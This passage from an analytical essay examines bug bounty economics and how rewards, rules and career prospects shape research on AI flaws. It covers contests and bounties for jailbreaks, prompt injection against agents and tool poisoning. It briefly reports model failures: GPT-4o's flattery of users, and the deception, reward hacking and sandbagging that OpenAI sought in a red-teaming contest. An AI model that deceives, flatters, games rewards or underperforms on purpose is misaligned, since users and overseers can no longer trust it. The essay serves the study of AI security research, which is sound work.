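However, the AI total had risen by 339% in a year, which implies that it was only about $480,000, or 0.7% of all payments, the year before. Valid AI reports rose by 210% over the same period, so the average payment for an AI flaw must have increased by about 40%. The average bounty for all flaws rose by 4%. Either companies had started to value AI flaws more highly or researchers were finding more serious ones.

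Payments for all flaws rose to $89.1 million in the year to June 2026. HackerOne's summary of that year does not give a dollar figure for AI, so the AI share can only be estimated roughly. According to the summary, valid AI reports grew 222% over two years. If they grew 210% in the first year, they grew only about 4% in the second. If the average payment also stayed the same, researchers would have earned about $2.2 million for AI flaws, or 2.4% of the total.

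This estimate could easily be wrong, because the two annual reports are hard to reconcile. HackerOne reported in its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) that the number of programs with AI in scope, or with a valid AI report, rose by 270% in one year. In November 2026, Sprague said the number with AI in scope had doubled in two years. HackerOne may have changed its definitions, in which case the real growth in AI reports could be much higher than 4%. The average payment may also have changed.

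HackerOne's totals also leave out OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which runs on the rival platform Bugcrowd, and Google's program, which Google runs itself. Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws by October 2025, about two years after it started accepting them. That averages roughly $215,000 a year, less than 2% of the nearly $12 million it paid in 2024 for flaws of every kind.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* lists six rewarded reports for OpenAI's safety program and an average payment of $250 over the previous three months. It says the program started in July 2025, which would make six strikingly low, but OpenAI announced the program as new in March 2026. Within days of that announcement, Quinn found two rewarded reports, with an average payment of $500. OpenAI may have run the program privately before announcing it.

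The essay describes the GPT-5.5 biology contest as open, so it was probably written between late April and July 2026. If the program did begin in March, researchers had earned six rewards in at most about four months, which is slow but not damning for a new program. The count is now at least several months old.

According to the essay, OpenAI's products were probably fairly robust already, though few researchers may have known about the program, or OpenAI may have been reluctant to pay. The public numbers can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include rejected reports. Even if all six researchers had received the maximum of $7,500, they would have earned $45,000 in total, less than OpenAI now offers for one universal jailbreak in biology. By comparison, OpenAI's security program had rewarded 417 reports since April 2023, with a recent average payout of about $590.

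Some AI bounties pay for problems other than technical attacks. Security problems such as prompt injection accounted for 65% of the growth in HackerOne's AI reports in the year to June 2025. The other 35% came from what HackerOne calls AI safety, which includes unethical uses and unreliable output. Valid reports of misinformation rose by 455% between 2024 and 2026, though perhaps from a very low base. A bank has good reason to pay for a report that its chatbot misquotes its fees, even though Google would not pay for that kind of report.

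### Flaws in the design of ordinary software

Bounties for business logic flaws in ordinary software offer a partial precedent for rewarding reports of systemic failures. A business logic flaw is a weakness in how a process works, such as a refund procedure that customers can abuse, and it can exist even when every line of code does what the programmer intended. Finding one requires understanding the business, and fixing it may mean redesigning the procedure.

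HackerOne's customers received 19% more valid reports of business logic flaws in the year to June 2025 but paid 5% less for them in total, so the average payment fell by about a fifth, to roughly $1,130. HackerOne concludes that companies undervalue design flaws. However, it profits when companies pay larger bounties, and its own figures only partly support that conclusion. Business logic flaws still earned much more per report than cross-site scripting (about $635), a very common bug that lets an attacker run malicious code in someone else's browser. Companies will evidently pay more for flaws that take insight to find.

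Business logic flaws differ from most systemic failures in AI because someone can exploit them and a researcher can prove them with a single example. A researcher can prove that a refund procedure is flawed by obtaining one refund they weren't owed.

### The conditions that systemic failures cannot meet

GPT-4o's flattery affected many people, but it would have had difficulty qualifying for any of these bounties. A researcher might have reproduced it easily by giving the model a set of bad ideas and showing that it praised most of them. But OpenAI's safety program, which was not yet public at the time, requires a fault that an attacker can abuse to cause material harm, and those conversations involved no attacker, only users who wanted help.

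The researcher would also have needed to propose a specific remedy. An outsider could have suggested restoring the previous version of the model, as OpenAI did, but could not have known which training changes had caused the problem. A lasting fix would presumably involve better tests and a different balance of reward signals. Under its rules, as quoted by ITPro, OpenAI "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". It considers flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they lead directly to user harm, but these must also have discrete steps to fix them.

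Dialect bias has a similar problem. A researcher could reproduce it on demand, but it involves no attacker and no obvious line of code to change. Google's feedback function would not help much, because it collects complaints about individual answers, and a single answer rarely reveals the bias.

Slow failures are also harder to study for a bounty because companies replace their models so often. OpenAI opened applications for its GPT-5.5 biology contest on 23 April 2026 and ended testing of that model on 27 July. A researcher who spent a year studying how a model affected its users might finish after the company had withdrawn it. The same failure could well exist in the next model, but the researcher would have to demonstrate it again. Short campaigns for newly launched features, like those OpenAI announced in November, have the same limitation.

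Companies that exclude these failures still treat large-scale harm as important. Under its older rules, Google considered how many users were at risk when it set awards, so a systemic failure could have scored very highly if it had been eligible. In one example from those rules, Google would pay for a technique that let somebody manipulate a business's Google Maps rating with a large volume of fake reviews, but not for a report that a particular business's ratings looked fake. The researcher had to show how an attacker could cause the harm. Someone who measures a chatbot's flattery or bias can show that people are being harmed, but has no attacker's technique to report.

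For most researchers, then, M is close to zero for both ordinary jailbreaks and systemic failures. Bounties therefore can't explain why jailbreaks make up most published attacks on language models. They better explain interest in prompt injection, which both OpenAI and Google reward when it harms a user. But valid prompt injection reports on HackerOne rose by 540% in the year to June 2025, before either company had launched its current program. Other companies were already paying for such reports, but they were also connecting models to email and private data for the first time, which gave researchers many more products to attack.

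## How bug hunters respond when rewards and rules change

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty program but not in several others. As far as Google knows, the products that hunters could attack stayed much the same. The raise is therefore close to the test that the incentive explanation needs, a change in rewards with the same flaws available to find. Those flaws were in conventional software such as websites and servers, so the results apply to AI only by analogy.

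### Google's reward increase

Google had barely changed these bug bounty rewards since 2013. It sorts its products into tiers by sensitivity, and Tier 0 covers those where a flaw could have global impact. The maximum reward for a Tier 0 flaw rose roughly 200%, from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for Tier 3, which covers the least important products, did not increase.

Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July to December 2024. They counted distinct bugs that Google's reviewers had classified as vulnerabilities, because most reports lead to nothing and several can describe the same fault. They excluded bugs from special grants and live events, which Google often aims at its best researchers. That left 957 bugs from 487 researchers. For comparison, they used 367 bugs from 199 researchers in two programs with unchanged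 rewards, one for abuse of Google's products and one for its open-source software.

In the program with higher rewards, the average number of bugs a month rose from 35.38 to 48.33, and the average payment per bug rose from $1,507.10 to $4,174.79. The elasticity of supply is the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in payment:

(48.33 − 35.38) / 35.38 = 36.6%

(4,174.79 − 1,507.10) / 1,507.10 = 177.0%

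elasticity = 36.6 / 177.0 ≈ 0.21

If Google doubled what it paid, it could expect about 20% more bugs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.088 to 0.451, so the response was modest even at the top of the range. It was also expensive, since these averages imply that the monthly bill rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional bug.

### Did the higher rewards cause the increase?

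A rise after July 2024 might have happened anyway. To check, Wang and colleagues used an event study, which looks for a break in a trend at the date of a known change. In its simplest form, they fitted this line to the monthly counts:

Y = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂DT + ε

Y is the number of bugs in a month, T is the number of months before or after July 2024, and D is 0 before the change and 1 from July onwards. β₀ measures the existing trend and ε is noise. If higher rewards brought an immediate jump, β₁ should be positive. If hunters responded gradually, perhaps because good bugs take months to find, the trend should get steeper, making β₂ positive.

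Both estimates were positive, at 13.06 bugs for the jump and 3.69 extra bugs a month for the slope, but both confidence intervals included zero. More robust versions of the tests didn't confirm an effect either, and six months of data is not much for fitting a trend.

The comparison programs' monthly count rose by 11%, from 14.88 to 16.5, so a general trend could explain some of the main program's increase but probably not all of it. The gap between the main program and the others widened after July 2024. No similar widening appeared when the researchers treated one of the other programs as if it had raised its rewards instead. With only three programs, however, this is a visual check and not a formal test.

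Google also launched and publicized a separate program for its cloud products in October 2024. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud bugs, about 40% of the original program's total, the overall increase disappeared. The announcement of the cloud program may have caused the increase, or a large grant that December may have drawn top researchers away from the rest of the program. Either way, the evidence that higher rewards led researchers to report more bugs overall is weak.

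### A much larger response for valuable bugs

The evidence is better for the bugs that Google most wanted.

| Type of bug | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 0.206 | 0.088 to 0.451 |
| High or critical severity | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit (exceptional reports) | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

Tier 0 bugs rose from 0.33 to 3.33 a month, and the average payment for them rose by 124%, from about $7,400 to about $16,600. In the simple regressions, these bugs showed both a jump and a steeper slope. The increases in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs also remained when cloud products were excluded.

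The interval is wide and the size of the effect is very uncertain because hunters found only about six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the change and about 20 in the six months after. The high-merit estimate is also unstable, since an earlier version of the paper put it at 2.16. Google redrew the categories in its reward table when it raised the amounts, so some of the shift between tiers could reflect how its staff sorted bugs. The severity of the attacks, which reviewers judge separately from the product's tier, responded no more than the total did.

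Still, hunters do seem to have changed what they looked for. Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications, fell from about 29% of bugs to about 14%, which implies a drop from roughly ten a month to seven. This happened even though Google had raised Tier 2 rewards too, increasing the maximum for the worst kind of flaw from $31,337 to $75,000. Hunters may have cared less about the amount than about how it compared with the $101,010 on offer for more sensitive products. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict this, since a bigger reward for one task means people give up more by spending time on another. But Tier 3 did not shrink, although its rewards hadn't changed, so hunters did not simply abandon whatever paid least.

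### Veterans and newcomers

Wang and colleagues then asked who had found the additional bugs. They defined veterans as people who had submitted a report before the increase, and newcomers as those who first submitted one afterwards.

Veterans found fewer bugs in total than before, though the drop was no larger than the usual one from hunters leaving in any six-month period. But they found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs than in the previous six months, so they seem to have shifted their attention to more valuable targets.

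Newcomers accounted for an unusually large share of all bugs. The number of people joining each month did not clearly rise, and most newcomers never found a valid bug. The larger share came from a small group who were highly productive in their first six months. Because the group was so small, a few people happening to join at the right time could have produced much of the effect. The tests for cause were also weak for both newcomers and veterans.

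It is also unclear where the productive newcomers came from. Hardly any had moved from the comparison programs, probably because skill with one kind of software doesn't transfer easily to another. They may have come from other companies' bounty programs, since no major competitor is known to have raised its rewards in that period and Google's had become relatively more attractive. If they did, some of the effort behind Google's additional bugs was diverted from other companies, and hunters' total effort may have grown much less than one would infer from Google's figures.

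Bug counts kept growing in 2025, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later that year. Hunters may have found most of the accessible ones by then.

### Low elasticity on HackerOne

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), an older study, found a similarly weak response across many companies. It used data from the bounty platform HackerOne from August 2014 to January 2020, with over 50,000 valid reports and more than 3,800 observations, each recording one program in one month. For a typical program, the elasticity of reports with respect to bounties was between 0.1 and 0.2. The median program received four valid reports a month, and the estimates imply that doubling its bounties would add roughly half a report a month.

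Sridhar and Ng conclude that money is not hackers' main motivation. They point out that this helps small companies, which can run a useful program without paying much. The conclusion also benefits HackerOne, which sells to such companies and employed one of the two authors.

This estimate is a less reliable measure than Google's of how hunters respond to a raise. Sridhar and Ng compared programs and months with different bounties, and had no sharp change in one company's rewards to study, like Google's in July 2024. They used statistical techniques to correct for bias that might come from two other variables, the arrival of new programs and the time companies took to fix bugs, but did not do the same for the bounty itself. They also had no data on severity. Severe bugs are hard to find, so a company that receives mostly severe bugs will pay more per report and get fewer reports, which could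 make high pay look less attractive to hunters than it is. Sridhar and Ng acknowledge that they probably underestimated the elasticity for this reason.

Their data also allow a rough test of whether hunters are drawn by reputation, since hunters who want fame should favor famous companies. Programs at the 75th percentile for Twitter followers received only about 0.09 more valid reports a month than those at the 25th. On a similar comparison, older programs received about 2.6 fewer reports a month than newer ones, presumably because hunters had already found the easy bugs.

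### What hunters say they want

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 hunters to list what affected their decisions. In a second survey, 159 hunters rated the resulting 54 factors, and the researchers then interviewed 24 people about their answers.

To rank the factors, they used a model that gives each one a worth, π. The probability that a hunter rates factor j above factor k is

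π_j / (π_j + π_k)

Bug hunters rated money highest among the benefits of bug hunting, with a worth of 0.191, followed by learning (0.170) and enjoyment (0.140). Career opportunities were in the middle at 0.091, and reputation, at 0.048, ranked above only gifts such as branded clothing. The chance that a hunter rates one benefit above another is the first benefit's worth divided by the sum of both worths. A hunter therefore has about an 80% chance of rating money above reputation, but only a 53% chance of rating it above learning.

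The low rank of reputation surprised the researchers, since earlier studies had suggested it might matter as much as money. Hunters may not like to admit to wanting fame, or they may value reputation mainly for what it brings. Several interviewees said that a good record helped them get invitations to private programs, and nine said that companies took hunters less seriously without one. A hunter could reasonably rate the invitations and the money highly and the reputation itself low. The career score is similarly ambiguous, because most of these people were under 30 and might have seen learning as preparation for a job.

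In the survey on how hunters chose between programs, scope ranked first at 0.156, followed by expected reward at 0.120 and familiarity with the technology at 0.113. Fifteen of the 24 interviewees preferred a wide scope, usually because more products meant more chances to find something. These hunters were considering p, the chance of a result, as well as M in the formula for return per week. One hunter looked for programs that paid nothing because bugs were easier to find there.

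### How the findings fit together

The two elasticities for total output are similar, at about 0.2 for Google and between 0.1 and 0.2 for HackerOne. These low figures appear to conflict with the survey, in which money ranked high, and Google's total appears to conflict with its Tier 0 result.

A hunter can care a great deal about money and still find few extra bugs when pay rises. Elasticity measures the change in bugs found, not in effort. Someone who doubles their hours on a well-tested website may find only slightly more bugs, and someone with a full-time job may have no spare hours. Money can also matter mainly in deciding whether to hunt at all, so if Google had cut its rewards to nothing, the response might have been much larger than the elasticity implies.

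The difference between ordinary and valuable bugs probably has to do with who finds them. HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners want exposure and care little about the size of the reward, whereas the best hackers have other options and are more sensitive to it. Akgul and colleagues found a similar split in their interviews. Three specialists in severe bugs wanted large rewards for them and cared less about rewards for other bugs. Three other hunters looked mainly at the payments for low- and medium-severity bugs because they did not expect to find a critical one. A higher top prize would attract the specialists but not the other hunters.

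Averages across all hunters obscure how strongly the most responsive ones react. The top 7% of hackers account for nearly 40% of valid reports, according to earlier research that Sridhar and Ng cite. Many of the rest have little chance of finding a Tier 0 bug, however large the reward. Only 13 of the 159 hunters in the survey called themselves experts.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a single dataset. Google's program also differs from most on HackerOne in ways unrelated to skill. For example, its average payment was about $1,500 even before the increase, while the typical bounty in Sridhar and Ng's sample was $367.

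For understanding what researchers study, the shift between types of bug matters more than the total. A company that raises its reward for one type can apparently get skilled people to look for it, including some who were already looking for something else.

### Floods of AI-generated reports

All of this research used data from before AI tools changed the economics of reporting bugs. Hunters now use language models to search code and write reports, and some submit the output without checking it. Many of these unchecked reports describe bugs that don't exist.

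As a hypothetical example, suppose a tool produces a report in two minutes and one report in a hundred earns $250. The sender makes $75 an hour on average. If an engineer at the company needs half an hour to check each report, the company spends 50 hours checking reports for every valid one it finds. The sender has no incentive to take that time into account.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in open-source software, later paused new reports because of an influx of AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek. That left Node.js, a platform for running web applications, without money for rewards, though InfoWorld reported that it would still accept and check reports.

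In March 2026, Google's open-source bug bounty program began to demand stronger proof for some reports, as described in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). The stricter rules evidently weren't enough, because in early October the program stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in Google's open-source products, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, describes the pause as temporary and notes that Google had praised AI for much of the year for making bug hunting more productive. Wang and colleagues had used this program as one of their two comparisons because its rewards were stable.

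GitHub, which hosts software projects, has kept its program open but restructured it. GitHub's *Raising the bar*, published in May 2026, allows hunters to use AI tools but holds them responsible for the accuracy of their reports. They must reproduce the bug and show what an attacker could do with it. In July, *Next chapter* split the program in two.

| Severity | Public program | Invited researchers |
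|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

To qualify for GitHub's higher rates, a researcher must have found one critical bug, two high-severity bugs, four medium or seven low. People without enough of a track record on HackerOne can submit up to four reports to the public program while they build one. GitHub says it wants to reward the quality of reports rather than the number.

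This sharply changes M for anyone good enough to qualify, and it gives newcomers another reason to find something quickly. Their first few bugs earn both a payment and progress towards rates three or four times as high. A newcomer could try for one critical bug, but might reasonably think seven small ones were a safer route.

Other platforms have made similar rules. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes many of them. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they earn a payment. Cantina requires a deposit with each report, which it keeps if the report is spam and refunds if the report is honest but wrong. In the made-up example above, a $5 deposit would cost the sender $495 for every 99 bad reports, more than the $250 from the good one. Code4rena limits submissions according to a score based on past reports. Bugcrowd, where the queue of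 reports grew by 334% in three weeks, announced in March 2026 that it would permanently ban people who submit worthless reports in bulk. Since July 2023, Sherlock has withheld payments from researchers with poor records, so such rules are not solely a response to AI.

Rules like these can also stop useful reports. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys that an attacker could have used to get into a system. Reviewers closed the reports without payment because there was no proof that the keys could do harm. GitGuardian would have had to carry out an actual attack to supply that proof.

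### When rules deter honest researchers

Oyama and colleagues model how rules of this kind affect the companies they are supposed to protect. In the model, a company pays a bounty if an honest researcher finds a severe bug first. If an attacker finds it first, the company suffers a breach, which costs much more.

The company first announces its bounty. Researchers then decide whether to take part, which costs each of them an amount c in time, deposits or paperwork. The more researchers there are, the less each can expect to earn. People join until the expected payoff from searching, after the cost of effort, just covers the cost of taking part:

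payoff(n) = c

where n is the number of researchers. When a platform makes its rules stricter, c rises and some researchers leave until the payoff for those who remain is high enough again. Attackers never submit reports, so the rules cost them nothing and none of them leave.

The main numerical example has ten attackers. Raising c from 0.1285 to 0.175 cuts the number of researchers from 25.8 to 8.8 (the model allows fractions of a person). Each remaining researcher has fewer rivals and searches harder, with effort rising from about 0.36 to 0.42. Total effort still falls from about 9.25 to 3.7 because so many researchers leave, so attackers win more of the races.

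The company also saves money, because it pays fewer bounties and has fewer reports to check. Oyama and colleagues assume that the cost of checking is proportional to researchers' total effort, and call the cost per unit of effort β. With their numbers, the change in the company's total cost is approximately

1.18 − 5.57β

The first term is the extra damage from attackers minus the savings on bounties, and the second is the savings on checking reports. The two are equal when β is about 0.21. The rules leave the company worse off below that value and better off above it.

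Companies with more to lose from a breach suffer more from strict rules. If checking reports costs nothing, the loss from the same change in c is 0.51 when a breach costs 10 and 11.01 when it costs 100. A company can raise its bounty, but in the example this wins back only some of the researchers, and the company still ends up worse off. If hunters respond as weakly to pay as Sridhar and Ng found, a higher bounty will not help much in practice.

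A platform might not notice that a company is becoming less safe as researchers leave, because statistics on the average hunter improve. Each remaining researcher's chance of winning a race rises from 1.69% to 2.30%.

However, the model omits the main benefit of the rules because it contains no worthless reports, and everyone who leaves in the model is a capable researcher. In reality, a deposit should deter someone who sends hundreds of unchecked reports far more than someone who sends a single good report. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a filter that removed only bad reports would be better than a barrier to everyone. The GitGuardian case shows that such a filter is hard to build.

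The numbers are also illustrative, and changing them moves the threshold a good deal. The model assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same bugs, which may be only partly true. In one dataset from the research organisation RAND, the share of bugs that two parties found independently was under 1% over 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. If attackers mostly look for different bugs, losing honest researchers does less harm than the model suggests. The model is still useful for showing that the rules do more harm as they deter more honest people, which a company will miss if it looks only at the length of its queue.

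### What carries over to AI flaws

Nobody has published a comparable study of what happens when a company raises its rewards for AI flaws. The closest evidence comes from Google's program for abuse, which added new AI products to its scope in 2025. Reports of exceptional quality increased that year, and Wang and colleagues found that most of the additional reports concerned those products. This fits the survey result that hunters look at scope first, but it may only mean that new products have a lot of bugs.

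The shift towards Tier 0 probably carries over to technical attacks on AI products. Prompt injection requires skills that many security researchers already have, and a company can describe the harm it will pay for, as Google and OpenAI do. If either company tripled its top award for hijacking an AI agent, some skilled hunters would very likely switch to that problem, perhaps from studying other AI flaws.

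Raising rewards brought Google few extra bugs, perhaps because hunters were already finding most of the easy ones. The same may not hold for ordinary jailbreaks. They are less likely to run out, especially now that a language model can reword old ones, so a general bounty on them could bring in a great many reports. The floods of reports in conventional software make it easier to understand why the companies refuse to offer one.

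It is harder to predict how rewards would affect research on systemic failures. Google's hunters moved between flaws in similar software, using similar skills, and even then very few moved between Google's own programs. Studying systemic failures requires different training and data. A larger reward might attract social scientists who have never submitted a bug report, but these studies included no such people. The response could also take years to appear, so an event study that stopped after six months would miss it.

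The new participation rules would have mixed effects on slow research. A limit of one report a day wouldn't burden a researcher who produces one a year, and might help if it shortened the queue. Track record requirements are worse, because someone whose studies each take a year could need most of a decade to build one. The demand for a working demonstration is probably the most serious obstacle, because a researcher who has found a bias across ten thousand answers can offer only statistics.

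Oyama and colleagues' model fits technical attacks on AI fairly well. People who want to misuse an AI model don't apply to its developer's bounty program, so the application forms for the private jailbreak bounties don't hinder them. Oyama and colleagues may even understate the risk. In their model, a researcher who gives up on a bounty for conventional software drops out, but someone who gives up on a jailbreak bounty may post the jailbreak on social media, where attackers can copy it.

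The economic model does not fit a failure like GPT-4o's flattery, because researchers have no attacker to race. With the number of attackers at zero, the company's costs no longer include damage from severe bugs, only the expense of paying researchers and reading their reports. Under those assumptions, the company would do best to deter everyone from studying the problem, however many users the flattery harmed.

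## How finding flaws leads to jobs

For someone starting a career, the largest reward for finding a flaw may be a job. People in ordinary computer security have gotten jobs by finding flaws since the 1990s, and the AI industry has copied many of their practices.

### How hackers became professionals

In the early 1990s, many people who broke into computer systems for fun used pseudonyms and swapped discoveries. In *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman trace how some of them became paid experts. In November 1993, Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a public mailing list for describing security flaws. Official advisories at the time were vague and could leave out important details. Bugtraq had no moderator until June 1995, so hackers could publish full details immediately. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, said it helped administrators protect their systems and pushed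 software companies to fix flaws. Opponents said it helped attackers, and some compared it to extortion.

Full disclosure also gave hackers a public record of their work. They posted alongside people at NASA and universities, who could see how good the work was. As paid security jobs appeared, some hackers started using their real names. One, who had wanted to join the industry from early on, recalled wanting "to laud the things I had done and attribute them to me".

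Microsoft was the hackers' favourite target. In March 1997, the developer Jeremy Allison released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, and Microsoft denied that this revealed a security flaw. Later demonstrations were harder to ignore. A Boston group called the L0pht promoted its own program for cracking Windows passwords, and the Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice, which let people with little skill take control of Windows machines.

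In 2002, Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company began hiring hackers. One was Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake, a security firm that merged with the L0pht in 2000. A member of the L0pht summed up Microsoft's new policy as "If you can't beat them, hire them." Publicity helped hackers get these jobs, but the dotcom boom and the attacks of 11 September 2001 also increased the demand for security staff. Hackers with a public record were well placed to benefit.

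### Stunt hacking

In their full report, *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman attribute hackers' acceptance as professionals partly to full disclosure and partly to PR stunts and work with journalists. They titled a talk about the report *Security by Spectacle*.

Critics call a demonstration "stunt hacking" when it seems designed more to impress an audience than to reduce a risk. Taking over a machine on stage may get a hacker into the newspapers, but quietly improving how a company stores passwords probably won't. The best defence of stunts is that quieter methods had failed. Software companies often dismissed flaws as theoretical, so the hacker group L0pht set out to "make the theoretical practical".

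Stunts are less useful for exposing harm that involves no break-in. *Hacking Security*, by Goerzen and Coleman, describes a 2019 USENIX Security conference talk by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer. Stamos showed a triangle whose small tip represented everything the audience worked on. The large base represented "abuse", meaning harm done by using a product in a technically correct way, such as harassing a former partner online. Stamos said abuse accounts for the vast majority of the harm that technology does to people, but he gave no measurements for the triangle, which was an illustration.

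Goerzen and Coleman add that sometimes the business model is the underlying flaw, for example when a social network promotes harmful posts because they attract clicks. Companies generally don't pay their security researchers to look for flaws of this kind. Goerzen and Coleman also think hackers became less willing to confront companies once they worked for them. If so, the prospect of a job could influence what people study before they are hired, and the job itself could influence what they study afterwards.

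People in other professions have investigated some of these failures. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica showed that advertisers could use Facebook's targeting tools to hide housing ads from certain groups. Reporters earn credit for exposing harm to the public, so they have a career reason to study failures that a security researcher might ignore.

### The security résumé

Security researchers now have several standard ways to prove their skill. They can get a flaw listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number, or speak at Black Hat or DEF CON, two large hacker conferences. Bounty platforms also rank hunters on leaderboards. All of these can work as signals in Spence's sense.

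Such a record is valuable partly because bounty work is insecure. Ellis and Stevens interviewed hackers for *Bounty Everything* and describe their work as piecework. Companies pay per bug, on terms that vary greatly, and deny hunters the job security and access that their own security staff have. A hunter who searches for a month and finds nothing earns nothing, which makes a slow project hard to afford and a salaried job attractive. Hunters told Akgul and colleagues that reputation mattered little to them, but they might still want a job that a good reputation could help them get.

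*The platformization of cybersecurity* (Plantin and Hurel, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 people who managed bounty programs. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd handle payments and introductions, but largely leave the managers to attract good hunters, deal with large numbers of poor reports, find the colleague responsible for the faulty product, and agree with the hunter on when to publish the flaw.

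To attract hunters, managers visit universities, teach people about complicated products, and move productive hunters from public programs into private ones, which usually pay better. One manager noticed that people preferred a $20 hoodie to a $50 gift card. Getting a flaw fixed can be harder than attracting hunters, because engineers sometimes deny that the flaw is serious or insist that someone else is responsible for it. One manager compared telling engineers about a flaw to telling people they have an ugly baby.

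Hardly any of the work of getting a bug fixed adds to anyone's public reputation. Plantin and Hurel describe hunters as working in a reputation-based market, where they want to explain quickly, online or at a conference, how they found a bug. Few people would attend a talk about persuading an engineer to fix it. The managers may exaggerate how eager hunters are for publicity, because that eagerness causes managers trouble. But if they are right, hunters have a reason to prefer bugs that make a good story.

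A systemic failure in an AI model would be especially difficult for such a manager. It may have several causes, as GPT-4o's flattery apparently did, so it may not be any one team's responsibility.

### Contests as a route to AI jobs

AI companies have used contests to find people who are good at attacking language models. Gray Swan, which tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, runs a contest platform called Arena. In its first contest, in September 2024, people competed for $40,000 by jailbreaking as many models as possible, as quickly as possible. The announcement Dziemian posted, *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, also promised winners priority consideration for jobs and internships at Gray Swan. The contest therefore directly rewarded attacks that are easy to demonstrate. Gray Swan (2024) counted 631 participants, who made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models.

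In June 2025, Gray Swan added weekly challenges called Proving Ground, which it advertised as "The Fastest Path to AI Red Teaming Careers" (Gray Swan, 2025). Each successful attack adds to a participant's profile, which they can show to employers. By then, Gray Swan had hired at least ten contractors from Arena's participants, as well as several full-time employees and some interns. In another announcement, Gray Swan said it had connected dozens of participants with contracts and jobs.

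These are small numbers. At one point Arena's home page listed about 6,600 members and $350,000 in rewards, an average of $53 per member. Even if fifty of them had found work through Arena, that would be less than 1%.

Even a small chance of a job can be worth more than the prizes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one member in 200 gets a job that pays $40,000 a year more than their current one. The average gain would be $200 per member in the first year, almost four times the average prize. For contestants, R may therefore be larger than M, even though most will never get a job this way.

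In October 2026, Gray Swan started its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It also redesigned Arena, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Arena now offers beginner challenges and training certificates, and top performers can be invited to work on tests for clients. Kahn puts the community at about 15,000 people, based on its chat server, while Gray Swan claims more than 23,000 in *Test Safety at Scale*. Neither figure shows how many people compete regularly.

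HackAPrompt, another series of contests, also invites visitors to launch a career in red teaming. Fellowships offer a more academic path. In 2026, Anthropic offered its fellows a stipend of $3,850 a week, a further amount of about $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs, and mentors including Carlini. More than 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. Anthropic runs several cohorts a year, so a fellow probably has only months to finish a project, which again favours quick ones.

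### What the contests reward

Contest organisers can choose to reward flaws other than jailbreaks. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 for new flaws in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models that anyone can download. Weedon reports in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (2025) that the company was interested in flaws that might be subtle, deeply hidden or slow to appear. They included deception, reward hacking (scoring well through a loophole without doing the intended task) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). A single transcript would rarely prove any of these, because a model that gives a wrong answer may have made a mistake.

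The prize fund was larger than the total Arena had paid out by June 2025. Contestants could also run the models on their own computers and inspect the models' internals without special access from OpenAI. The contest shows that a company can offer a lot of money for work on low-visibility failures.

Weedon, who has worked on trust and safety at technology companies, welcomed the contest but criticised its emphasis on novelty. OpenAI wanted flaws that nobody had reported before, which left little room for known problems such as misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, or models that work worse in some languages. OpenAI also did not make clear which flaws it considered known or whether it had dealt with them. Someone who carefully measured a familiar harm could therefore struggle to win a prize, just as researchers can struggle to publish replications.

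The organisers of a red-teaming challenge at DEF CON also tried to get beyond one-off jailbreaks, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. But the clearest change in contests has been from chatbots to agents. In spring 2025, AISI and Gray Swan ran a month-long contest in which people tried to make agents do any of 44 harmful things. Gray Swan (2025) recorded 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and 62,000 of the attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran with Gray Swan and others.

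The security company Pangea ran a contest in March 2025 in which people tried to talk a chatbot into revealing passwords. CrowdStrike, which has since bought Pangea, held a $100,000 contest about agents, *Agents of Chaos*, in September 2026. It covered techniques including tool poisoning, which is tampering with an agent's tools to change what the agent does next.

Pwn2Own, a long-running contest for attacks on widely used software, now has AI categories. Trend Micro reports that contestants attempted 10 of the 13 AI targets in 2026, including all three coding agents.

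The October 2026 Arena contest was entirely about prompt injection against agents. Setting up such an attack takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, which counts against the idea that career rewards always draw people to the easiest work. However, these attacks are still easy to demonstrate.

### What employers ask for

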